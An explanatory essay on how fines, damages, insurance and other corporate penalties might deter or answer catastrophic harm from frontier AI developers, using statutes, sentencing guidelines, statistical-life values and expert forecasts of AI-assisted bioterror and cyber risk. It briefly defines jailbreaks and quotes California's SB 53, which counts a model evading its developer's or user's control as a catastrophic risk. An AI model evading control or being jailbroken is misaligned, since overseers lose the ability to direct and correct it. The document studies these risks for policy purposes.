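# Fines and Other Corporate Penalties for Catastrophic AI Harm

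## What corporate penalties are meant to do

Corporate penalties are the sanctions that courts and regulators impose on a company, rather than on the individuals who run it, for breaking the law or causing harm. The most familiar is the fine, which is money the company pays to the state. Legislatures designed most of these penalties for ordinary harms, such as a polluted river or a fatal factory accident. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, could cause much greater harm. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, all current American bills on frontier AI set the threshold for catastrophe at 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage.

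Suppose a developer's model helps a terrorist group build a biological weapon, and thousands of people die. Investigators find that the developer skipped a safety test it had promised to run. A judge has to decide what should happen to the company, which a legislator had to decide years earlier without knowing the facts.

In 2026, Illinois lawmakers considered SB 3444, a bill under which a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, according to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that the protection covered death or serious injury to 100 or more people and property damage above $1 billion, even where the model had helped someone make a nuclear or biological weapon. To qualify, the developer had to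 have a public safety plan. In April 2026, OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it, and experts told Munis that it was unlikely to pass. Possible responses to catastrophic harm range from SB 3444, under which a merely careless developer would owe its victims nothing, to having a court close the company down.

### Four purposes

Penalties on companies have four purposes. The first is to deter harm, since managers who expect a penalty take more care. The second is to compensate victims for their losses. The third is to publicly condemn the company's wrongdoing, which is worthwhile even if nobody behaves differently afterwards. The fourth is to prevent the same company from repeating the harm, either by changing how it works or by stopping its work.

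American federal judges pursue all four aims when they sentence a company for a crime. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2024), the judge must, whenever practicable, order the company to remedy the harm, which the Commission does not count as punishment. The fine is separate and depends on the seriousness of the offence and the company's culpability. Seriousness is usually measured by the largest of three amounts: the company's gain, the victims' loss and a figure in a table. Culpability goes up if the company tolerated crime or obstructed justice, and down if it had a working compliance programme or reported itself. Judges can add probation, a period of court supervision, to make a repeat less likely. If a company existed mainly to commit crimes, the Commission wants a fine large enough to take all the company's assets.

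The closest existing parallel to the AI case is corporate manslaughter, which a company commits in England and Wales when gross failures in its management cause a death. The Sentencing Council's *Corporate manslaughter* gives judges three objectives for the fine, which are punishment, deterrence and the removal of any gain from the offence. Repaying the loss is not an objective, and the Council writes that fines "cannot and do not attempt to value a human life in money." The fine must still have enough economic impact to get the attention of managers and shareholders. For a company with a turnover above £50 million, the judge starts at £7.5 million in the more serious category and can normally go up to £20 million. The law sets no maximum, and judges may go outside the range for a very large company. They must also consider whether the fine would put the company out of business, which the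 Council says may sometimes be acceptable.

The main purpose of a fine is deterrence. In principle fines should deter well, because companies exist largely to make money and a fine takes money away. But *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Pfleiderer and Atkinson, 2026) points to abundant evidence that enforcement often fails to deter companies from breaking the law and doing serious harm. This evidence concerns penalties as states have actually used them, so it remains an open question whether larger or more certain fines would work.

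A fine can condemn a company's conduct, but a small one may seem to excuse it. The utility Pacific Gas & Electric pleaded guilty to causing more than 80 deaths in a California wildfire and paid the maximum criminal penalty of $3.4 million. That was less than $42,000 per death, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *When "Good" Corporate Governance Creates Incentives for Bad Behavior*. English judges can condemn a company regardless of the size of the fine. In manslaughter cases, they ordinarily make a publicity order, which requires the company to announce its conviction.

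Fines do little to directly prevent a company from repeating the harm. Paying one does not repair a faulty model or rebuild a safety team, and a heavy fine can use up the money needed to do so. The Sentencing Council therefore asks judges to consider whether a fine would make it harder for the company to comply with the law. It also asks them to weigh the effect on employees, customers and the local economy, but not on shareholders or directors. This partly addresses the common complaint that corporate fines hurt innocent people.

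### Fines, damages and the other tools

A fine goes to the state, so it doesn't compensate victims unless a legislature chooses to pass the money on to them. Damages are money that a court orders a company to pay to the people it harmed, normally after they sue. If the company can't afford both, paying the fine leaves less money for victims. Under American sentencing rules, when a company owes both a fine and restitution (an order in a criminal case to repay the victims), its payments go to restitution first.

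The U.S. Sentencing Commission allows judges to drop several kinds of restitution order when there are too many victims to make restitution practicable, or when determining the cause and amount of each victim's losses would overburden the sentencing. A mass-casualty event involving an AI model could easily meet both conditions. If a judge dropped restitution, the victims would have to bring their own lawsuits.

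What victims must prove in those lawsuits depends on the standard of liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful, whereas under negligence the victims must show that it failed to take reasonable care. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios, for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that American courts are unlikely to apply strict liability to AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, though the industry has few settled norms of care. The companies may also dispute which of them should pay, since one may have built the model, another hosted it and a third turned it into a product. Courts sometimes add punitive damages, a sum above the victim's loss, to punish or deter.

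An insured company pays premiums in advance, and its insurer pays the victims, up to the limit of the policy. If the law makes cover compulsory, the insurer can also keep a company from operating by refusing to cover it. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) proposes insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy cover nor raise enough capital of its own could not deploy the model.

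Court orders can change how a company operates. A judge may require the company to fix the fault that caused the harm, or may impose a structural restriction, which limits what the company may own, build or run. American judges can also order a convicted company to set up a trust fund for future harm from its offence, if the size of that harm can be reasonably estimated. Few other existing sentencing rules deal with damage that has not yet happened.

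Prosecutors can also charge the people who run a company. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) argues that AI executives who knowingly endanger the public should face personal legal consequences, in addition to any penalty on their companies. The obvious advantage of charging individuals is that they can be sent to prison, which is impossible for a company.

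The most drastic tool is judicial dissolution, a court order that ends the company's legal existence. The same power over corporate charters has milder uses. For example, *Reconstituting Corporate Power & Accountability*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, proposes turning offending companies into public benefit corporations (companies with a stated public purpose as well as a commercial one) on terms the state writes.

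### Two meanings of "offset"

Critics of fines often conflate two claims when they object that no fine could offset a catastrophe. A numerical example helps separate them. It involves a developer worth $500 billion, with yearly revenue of $50 billion, and three events: a threshold event that does $1 billion of harm, a large disaster that does $100 billion and a pandemic-scale event that does $10 trillion.

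Offsetting the harm can mean repaying it. The example developer could repay the harm from the threshold event with about a week's revenue. The harm from the large disaster equals a fifth of the company's value, but it could be hard to repay because much of that value is expected future profits, which investors would mark down sharply after such a disaster. The harm from the pandemic-scale event is twenty times what the company is worth. In all three cases, no payment can bring back the dead, and a payment to the state would not reach the survivors. In this sense of offsetting, the critics are right about the largest harms.

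In the other sense, offsetting the harm means canceling the incentive to run the risk. Economists call a danger that a company creates and other people bear a negative externality, and their standard remedy is to make the company bear the cost. Weil gives an example in which deploying an AI system carries a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm, the probability multiplied by the loss, is $2 billion, which the developer in the example earns in about two weeks. If the developer had to pay $2 billion whenever it ran this risk, it would save money by adopting any precaution that removed the risk for less. The payment could deter the company from taking the risk even though it would cover only a small fraction of a trillion-dollar loss.

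This works only if the company is charged for the risk itself before a catastrophe, because afterwards it cannot pay. Weil would impose punitive damages after near misses, events with limited harm that reveal a risk of far greater harm. A regulator could in principle use the same calculation to set a fine. Either way, somebody has to notice the risk and estimate its probability, and the estimate will be contestable. Weil concedes that making the estimate is a formidable challenge, but replies that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on some such estimate, and that a jury looking at a system that has already failed knows more than a regulator did before its release. The reply is fair, but it does not help with a catastrophe that gives no warning, as Weil also acknowledges.

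Whether liability is meant mainly to compensate victims or to prevent harm affects how legislators design a law. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators must carry insurance up to a cap on their liability, and the public bears the risk above it. Weil thinks this model makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. An operator that will never pay for losses above the cap has less reason to prevent them.

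### Limited liability

Company law already has a similar cap. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested. Someone who holds $10,000 of shares in the example developer loses at most $10,000 if its model causes a pandemic, and the victims cannot claim that person's house or savings. The rule has a sound purpose, since few people would invest in a large business if its debts could ruin them.

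Limited liability weakens the deterrent effect of penalties for catastrophic risks. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion. If it causes a $100 billion disaster and pays in full, its shareholders bear the entire loss. If it causes a pandemic-scale event costing $10 trillion, they lose their $500 billion and other people bear the remaining $9.5 trillion. Financially, the shareholders are no worse off than if the catastrophe had cost $500 billion, yet they keep all the profits if a risky model turns out well. A company that owns too little to pay for the harm it may cause is called judgment-proof, and the threat of having to pay deters it less.

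A parent company is also a shareholder, so it can normally lose only what it put into the subsidiary. A developer could therefore limit its losses further by placing its most dangerous work in a subsidiary with little money. English judges sentencing an organisation for corporate manslaughter normally consider only that organisation's finances, unless someone shows that a linked organisation's resources are available.

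Limited liability does not protect the company's own assets or shield executives from liability for their own crimes. The U.S. Sentencing Commission starts from the principle that individuals remain responsible for their own criminal conduct, even when the company is also liable.

### Two meanings of "proportionate"

Nearly everyone agrees that a penalty should be proportionate. Economists mean that it should match the harm, or the expected harm if the company has only risked causing it, while lawyers mean that it should not be excessive for the offence.

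In the United States, proportionality in the legal sense has constitutional force because the Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines. The leading Supreme Court case is *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the country with $357,144 without reporting it, as federal law requires for sums above $10,000, and the government wanted to keep all of it. The Court refused because taking the full amount would be grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offence.

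The two tests can give different results if the developer skipped its safety test but nobody was hurt. If the omission created a 0.2 percent chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, the economist's fine is $2 billion. A judge who looks at what the company actually did may see a missed procedure with no victims and strike down a fine of that size. Conversely, a company that falsified safety records may deserve a severe sentence even if the danger was slight, because the deceit is itself a serious wrong.

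Much depends on how a court measures the gravity of an offence, which the U.S. Supreme Court is now considering in *Jouppi v. Alaska* (2026). Alaska took a pilot's $95,000 aeroplane because the pilot knew that a passenger's grocery bag held a six-pack of beer on a flight to a village that bans alcohol. The state's highest court upheld the forfeiture by citing the general harm that alcohol does in rural Alaska. Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court to Decide Standard for Analyzing Excessive Fines Clause Challenge* (2026) explains that the justices will decide whether courts should weigh the particular defendant's wrongdoing or the offence in the abstract, and that the abstract approach allows larger fines. It adds that courts are still working out whether the Eighth Amendment covers penalties for civil infractions at all.

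The abstract approach would help a regulator fine a developer for a danger that never materialised, because almost any breach of an AI safety rule looks grave when judged by the catastrophe the rule is meant to prevent. The case-specific approach would make such a fine much harder to defend. The justices seemed deeply divided when they heard the case on December 1, 2026, according to NPR's *Supreme Court justices seem split over fine for a beer-carrying plane* (2026), and Jones Day expects a ruling by July 2027. In the meantime, legislators can probably reduce the uncertainty through how they define the offence. Under either approach, breaking a rule against exposing the public to a catastrophic risk is graver than breaking a rule about filing a document.

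## Putting a figure on the harm

To judge whether a fine matches the harm, someone first has to estimate the harm. After an ordinary accident, a court can add up hospital bills and repair costs. In a catastrophe, most of the loss is likely to be people's lives, which have no market price. English judges don't try to put a monetary value on lives when they sentence a company for manslaughter, but economists and regulators routinely do when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

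### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $142 to remove it. Together they would pay $14.2 million to save, on average, one life. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay for a little more safety, not how much money they would accept in exchange for their lives.

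The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million in 2012. The department adjusts the figure for prices and real incomes. Not all regulators value every death equally. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed in 2023 to double the value for children. A Federal Register notice (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who saw "no sound rationale" for the commission's approach.

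To estimate the cost of a catastrophe, an analyst first multiplies the number of deaths by the value of a statistical life. The analyst then adds illnesses and injuries, each usually valued at a fraction of that amount. The total also includes output lost when businesses close or people cannot work, and damage to property, including data and software. The value of a statistical life already reflects the income a person would have lived on, so adding the lost wages of people who died counts the same loss twice.

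The table applies this method to the three example events. Their casualty numbers are illustrative, and each serious injury or illness counts as 5 percent of a death, or $710,000.

| | Threshold event | Large disaster | Pandemic-scale event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 50: $710 million | 5,000: $71 billion | 500,000: $7.1 trillion |
| Serious injuries or illnesses | 200: $142 million | 20,000: $14.2 billion | 2 million: $1.42 trillion |
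| Lost output | $50 million | $10 billion | $1.48 trillion |
| Property damage | $98 million | $4.8 billion | Negligible |
| Total | $1 billion | $100 billion | $10 trillion |

Deaths make up 71 percent of each total, so the result depends heavily on the value of a statistical life. With the department's 2012 figure, the pandemic-scale event would cost about $6.9 trillion instead of $10 trillion. At the current figure, one million deaths cost $14.2 trillion, not counting illness or lost output, which is 28 times what the example developer is worth.

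Estimates of COVID-19's cost are of the same order of magnitude, but they measure different things. *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (Cutler and Summers, 2020) puts the cost to the United States alone at $16 trillion. Nearly half of that was lost output, $4.4 trillion was for 625,000 deaths at $7 million each, and the rest was for lasting illness and poorer mental health. The International Monetary Fund's *A Disrupted Global Recovery* (Gopinath, 2022) puts the loss through 2024 at $13.8 trillion in output worldwide, excluding deaths. Valuing the deaths in Cutler and Summers' estimate at today's $14.2 million each would add about $4.5 trillion to their total.

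The death toll is uncertain too. The World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that the pandemic led to 14.9 million more deaths in 2020 and 2021 than would normally be expected. Governments had reported only 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths. A study in *The Lancet* by the COVID-19 Excess Mortality Collaborators (2022) estimated 18.2 million excess deaths for the same two years. Many countries do not register all their deaths, so both teams had to model the unregistered deaths, as well as how many people would have died without the pandemic.

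At the American value of a statistical life, 14.9 million deaths would cost about $212 trillion, roughly twice what the world produces in a year. Economists often use a lower value for poorer countries, because people there can pay less for safety. The estimated harm from the same pathogen then depends on where it spreads, which many people will find objectionable. A regulator that bases a fine on harm has to choose between one value for everyone and a value that varies with income, and should disclose its choice.

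### When the law calls a harm catastrophic

Legislators have avoided most of these calculations by choosing a threshold. California's SB 53 covers foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A model that killed 60 patients by giving them the wrong dose would probably fall outside the definition.

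New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has almost the same definition as California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier text from the New York State Senate set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill, went to committees of the House of Representatives in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its numbers match California's. The bill's text, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), excludes any loss in share value from property damage. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, California's law has the same exclusion and New York's definition is identical. Without this exclusion, a fall in share prices could make a minor incident count as a catastrophe under the law.

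The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has drafted a model state bill that would hold developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Its summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), sets a higher threshold for deaths and injuries but also counts disruption of critical infrastructure.

| | Deaths | Serious injuries | Property damage | Period |
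|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50, counted with injuries | More than 50, counted with deaths | More than $1 billion | Single incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same | Same | Same | Single incident |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Same | Same | Same | Single incident |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | 100 or more | 500 or more | $1 billion or more, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | One event or any 12 months |

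The thresholds for deaths and property roughly agree. At $14.2 million each, 51 deaths cost $724 million and 100 deaths cost $1.42 billion. The injury threshold in the first three texts is much lower, since 51 serious injuries cost about $36 million under the 5 percent assumption above. The model bill's 500 injuries cost $355 million, which is closer to its other thresholds.

The period over which a law counts losses may matter more than the dollar amounts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the FBI reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. The median expert in the institute's panel expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Much of the extra $24 billion would probably come from many separate frauds, each far below $1 billion. A law that counts single incidents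 would leave out most of it, but the model bill could cover it if one developer's AI model caused enough damage within a year.

None of these definitions has a higher tier for worse catastrophes, so an event that costs $1 billion and one that costs $10 trillion both count as catastrophic. California caps its fine at $1 million per violation in either case. The thresholds therefore help decide which companies and risks the law covers, but they are of little use for setting the size of a penalty.

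### How much AI adds to the risk

The probability of a catastrophe is harder to estimate than its cost. Researchers have no record of AI-enabled pandemics from which to calculate a rate, so they ask experts, build models or do both.

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again assuming AI had reached particular capabilities. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3 percent to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity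 organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

The same experts thought that precautions would remove most of the added risk. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions) and the law required synthetic DNA makers to screen their customers and orders.

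*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025) models the risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group. It starts with the number of people worldwide who have relevant training, then estimates how many could make a virus, how many of those would try in a given year, how many the authorities would stop, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. Righetti assumed that AI had taught laboratory skills to an extra 10 percent of science graduates and could also help plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the estimated number of people able to engineer a virus rose from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent.

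That adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at about $100 billion, or $8 million per death. At the Department of Transportation's figure, the same deaths would cost $170 billion. Both totals assume that nobody takes further precautions, and both are very uncertain. The model's estimate with AI's help is 14,000 deaths a year, with a 90 percent range of 1,200 to 305,000, or $17 billion to $4.3 trillion at the department's figure. Six experts and five forecasters reviewed the work, and their middle estimate was lower, at 8,000 deaths.

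There is at least some history to draw on for cyberattacks. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) covers worms, programs that spread by themselves between computers, that destroy or lock data. It estimates that WannaCry cost about $1 billion in 2017 and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worse versions of either could plausibly have cost about $100 billion. A worm could therefore do as much harm as the large disaster without killing anyone.

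Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the rare kind of attack code that such worms depend on. In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance of a $10 billion attack in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The question assumed that the models had no safeguards and that anyone could download them. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents, and the survey came before Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was far better at writing such code. The median expert had expected AI to reach the required level in 2031, which now looks too late to Halstead and Righetti.

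The Forecasting Research Institute asked a broader question in a survey it ran from May to June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster, a generalist with an outstanding forecasting record, gave 70 percent, and the general public gave 35 percent. The expert and superforecaster figures suggest that a harm above the legal threshold is more likely than not, but they are much less informative about the largest harms, because an event that kills 50 people counts even if it does far less than $100 billion of damage.

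### The sceptics' case

Sceptics doubt that answering people's questions about a virus enables them to produce one. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the sceptics' best evidence, a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while the others also had AI models from summer 2025. In the internet-only group, 6.6 percent completed all three main tasks, compared with 5.2 percent in the group with AI. The median forecaster had predicted 12 percent for the internet-only group and 27 percent for the group with AI.

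After learning the result, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 only slightly, from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent. This seems about right, because so few novices succeeded that the comparison was between about five people and four. The trial rules out a large benefit for novices from those models. It provides little evidence about trained biologists, who are the more worrying group, or about the stronger models released since. The forecasters said that a fivefold advantage for AI users in a repeat of the trial would raise their estimate to 0.7 percent.

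An attacker also needs a laboratory, equipment and materials. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* argues that these physical obstacles still matter but are weakening, partly because some sellers of synthetic DNA do not screen orders.

Sceptics have a stronger case on some kinds of cyberattack. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* calculates that an attack on the grid would have to cut off around 100 million people for about a week to do $100 billion of damage. Such an attack would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The main obstacle is coordinating attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets, and no single AI capability would remove it, though a $10 billion attack looks considerably easier.

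The forecasts could also be too low. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out that analysts can assign probabilities only to disasters they have thought of, and that people tend to infer future risks from past ones. Righetti's model, for example, leaves out attacks by states. Carpenter and colleagues propose that analysts first systematically write and refine catastrophic scenarios, then estimate the likelihood and damage of each as an insurer would. This would leave fewer omissions, though nobody could know how many fewer.

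### Expected harm

Very different risks can have the same expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the size of its harm. A certain threshold event, a 1 percent chance of the large disaster and a 1-in-10,000 chance of the pandemic-scale event all have an expected harm of $1 billion. A seemingly trivial error in estimating a probability can greatly change the penalty. If the true chance of the pandemic-scale event is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $10 billion.

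A developer should be penalized only for the risk it adds. In the 2025 survey, AI raised the yearly chance of an epidemic by 1.2 percentage points. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people costs at least $1.42 trillion at the American value per life, so the added expected harm is about $17 billion a year. That figure covers AI as a whole, so a regulator would still have to divide it among developers. The safeguards in the survey reduced the risk by 0.85 percentage points, which makes them worth about $12 billion a year.

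The sceptics' numbers give a smaller result. If a new trial found a fivefold advantage for AI users, the rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent would add about $5.7 billion a year in harm. If AI gave attackers no help, the added harm would be zero.

Using the median forecast can also mislead, because expected harm depends on the average. Suppose three equally credible experts put the chance of an epidemic at 0.01, 0.3 and 3 percent. The median is 0.3 percent, but the average is 1.1 percent. For a loss of $1.42 trillion, the median puts expected harm at $4.3 billion and the average puts it at nearly $16 billion. Real forecasts can differ this much. Before the trial results came out, estimates from the middle half of Parry and colleagues' forecasters ranged from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold spread.

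A regulator could deal with the uncertainty by publishing a range and explaining where in it the penalty falls. A figure that looked more precise would be easier to attack in court. But refusing to make an estimate would not avoid the problem because, as Weil points out, every policy for reducing AI risk relies on one.

### When an attacker is also to blame

In many of these scenarios, a person deliberately kills people with a model's help. The attacker is more blameworthy than the developer, but may be dead, unidentified or penniless. The developer may also have been the only party with both a reason to take precautions and the money to pay for them.

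Most of the texts compared above require the model to have contributed materially to the harm, which is a fairly easy test to meet. Gluck notes that New York dropped stricter language, under which the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions a "substantial factor". California also excludes information that was publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. These tests determine whether a harm counts, but not what share of it is attributable to the developer.

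One way to calculate the developer's share of the harm is to compare the risk with and without the model. In Righetti's estimate, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent. If an attack then happened and investigators knew nothing else about it, there would be an 85 percent chance that it would not have happened without AI. The developer's share of a $100 billion loss would be $85 billion. Evidence about the particular attack could raise or lower that share. Investigators might learn from chat logs that the attacker had failed for months until the model fixed the problem, or that the model had only repeated information from a textbook.

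A court might instead divide the loss by blame and give the developer, say, 20 percent. This would weaken deterrence, though it may seem fairer. Imagine a safeguard that costs $4 billion and would prevent $10 billion of expected harm. A developer that expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm would save $2 billion by installing the safeguard, which is less than it costs, so it wouldn't install it. If the developer expected to pay for all of that harm, it would install the safeguard.

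The same reasoning applies to a DNA company that could have stopped the attack by screening an order. If the developer and the DNA company each paid the full amount, the total would exceed the harm. That is tolerable for fines but harder to justify for damages, because the victims would receive more than they lost.

Comparing the risk with and without the model does not work when several models are equally capable. If an attacker could have got the same help from any of three developers, removing one model would have changed nothing, and each developer could claim that its share of the harm was zero. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would divide the loss among the developers involved according to how much each contributed. At least one developer would then have to pay, but a developer whose model the attacker never used would owe nothing, even if its model was just as dangerous.

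### Where pricing fails

The value of a statistical life comes from people's choices about small risks to themselves. It measures what 100,000 people would together pay to avoid one death among them. It becomes less reliable as the risk grows, because nobody can pay more than they own, even to escape certain death. Adding up deaths one by one also leaves out the further harm done when a large part of a society dies at once and hospitals, farms and governments stop working.

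Money can support the families of people who died, and the prospect of paying can prevent later deaths, but no payment can compensate the dead themselves. This is also true of a single fatal accident. In a catastrophe, deaths make up most of the loss, at 71 percent of the cost in each of the example events.

Forecasters also consider far larger events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 10 percent chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progressed rapidly, and a 2 percent chance if it progressed slowly. At the American value of a statistical life, the deaths of a tenth of humanity would cost more than $11,000 trillion, which is about a hundred times the world's annual output and more than any company, insurer or government could pay.

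If humanity died out, nobody would be left to enforce a penalty or receive the money. Only a charge imposed beforehand could influence a developer, and it would be huge even for a tiny risk. If we value everyone now alive at $14.2 million each and ignore everyone who might have been born later, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected harm of about $116 billion, which is more than two years' revenue for the example developer. A charge of that size would in practice forbid the activity, so a legislator who accepted the estimate could ban it directly.

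## Working out how large a fine would have to be

If a company's managers think they have an even chance of escaping punishment for breaking a safety rule and doing $1 billion of harm, a $1 billion fine will deter them about as much as a $500 million fine they were sure to pay. Economists correct for this by setting the fine at the harm divided by the probability of punishment.

### The standard formula

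Let h be the harm, f the fine, and p the probability that the state catches the company and makes it pay. On average, the company expects to pay p × f for the breach. That equals the harm when

f = h / p

A company that faces this fine and cares only about money breaks the rule only if it gains more than everyone else loses. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace the formula to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham in 1789.

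| Chance of paying | Threshold event | Large disaster | Pandemic-scale event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | $1 billion | $100 billion | $10 trillion |
| 50 percent | $2 billion | $200 billion | $20 trillion |
| 10 percent | $10 billion | $1 trillion | $100 trillion |

At a 50 percent chance, the example developer's fine would be about two weeks' revenue for the threshold event, 40 percent of the company's value for the large disaster, and 40 times its value for the pandemic-scale event. At a 10 percent chance, the fine for even the large disaster would be twice the company's value.

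The state can also change p by hiring more or fewer inspectors. The economist Gary Becker added this choice to Bentham's account in 1968, according to *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005). Inspectors cost the state much more than fines do, so Becker's reasoning favours high fines and few inspectors. A $20 billion fine that one in twenty violators pays gives the same average penalty as a $2 billion fine that half of them pay, but it needs far less inspection. Once the fine takes everything the company owns, raising it further has no effect, and the state can strengthen the threat only by catching more violators.

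If a company is sure to be caught, there is no reason to set the fine at a multiple of the harm. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) apply this reasoning to lawsuits, arguing that courts should ordinarily award more than the victim's loss only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

Nobody knows how large p would be for a frontier developer. Everyone would notice a pandemic, but investigators would still have to trace it to a particular model, and an attacker who had downloaded the model might leave no chat logs with the developer. A skipped safety test is easy to trace to a developer, but the developer can easily hide it. *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981) argues that safety violations are harder to detect than price-fixing, the corporate crime that economists had mostly studied. A price-fixing ring needs many companies to keep a secret, whereas a safety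 violation can stay inside one. Safety violations also tend to involve questions of judgment, so the people responsible can persuade themselves that they did nothing illegal, and prosecutors struggle to prove intent.

Court errors also raise the fine required. Suppose that judges wrongly clear 20 percent of the violators who come before them and wrongly fine 10 percent of the innocent companies. For a company that comes before a judge, having broken the rule then raises the chance of a fine from 10 percent to 80 percent, an increase of only 70 percentage points. If the state investigates half of all companies, guilty or not, these errors raise the fine required for a $1 billion harm from $2 billion to about $2.9 billion.

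### When the fine exceeds what the company owns

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considers someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident costing $100,000. That person will treat the accident like one costing $30,000, because either would take everything they have. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million of assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the utility could never lose more than $100 million. It might also spend too little on running the plant safely. Field studies of environmental harm have found this effect.

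In Shavell's model, a company spends x on care, which lowers the probability q(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society is best off when x + q(x)h is as small as possible, so the company should keep spending until another dollar of care prevents only one dollar of expected harm. But a company that is indifferent to risk and owns only w, which is less than h, minimises x + q(x)w instead. For the example developer and the pandemic-scale event, h is 20 times w, so the developer stops spending on care when another dollar would still prevent $20 of expected harm.

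The developer also has no financial reason to contain a disaster that has already ruined it. Its shareholders gain nothing from an emergency plan that would keep a $500 billion disaster from growing into a $10 trillion one.

Coffee called this limit the deterrence trap. In one of his examples, a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million by committing a crime, with an 8 percent chance of being caught. The fine would have to be $12.5 million to cancel the gain. The company can't pay that, so on average the crime is profitable however large the fine is. Borrowing is unlikely to help much, since banks hesitate to lend to a newly convicted company whose victims may be about to sue. Letting the company pay in instalments amounts to a discount unless the court charges a high rate of interest.

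Coffee's arithmetic requires a smaller fine than the standard formula does, because it compares the fine with the company's gain and leaves out the harm. This makes a large difference for a very rich company. If the example developer gained $5 billion by skipping a safety test and releasing a model early, the threat of losing all $500 billion would make that unprofitable as long as the chance of losing it was above 1 percent. Coffee doubted in 1981 that more than a few companies, if any, could pay a $100 million fine, but the example developer takes in that much in less than a day.

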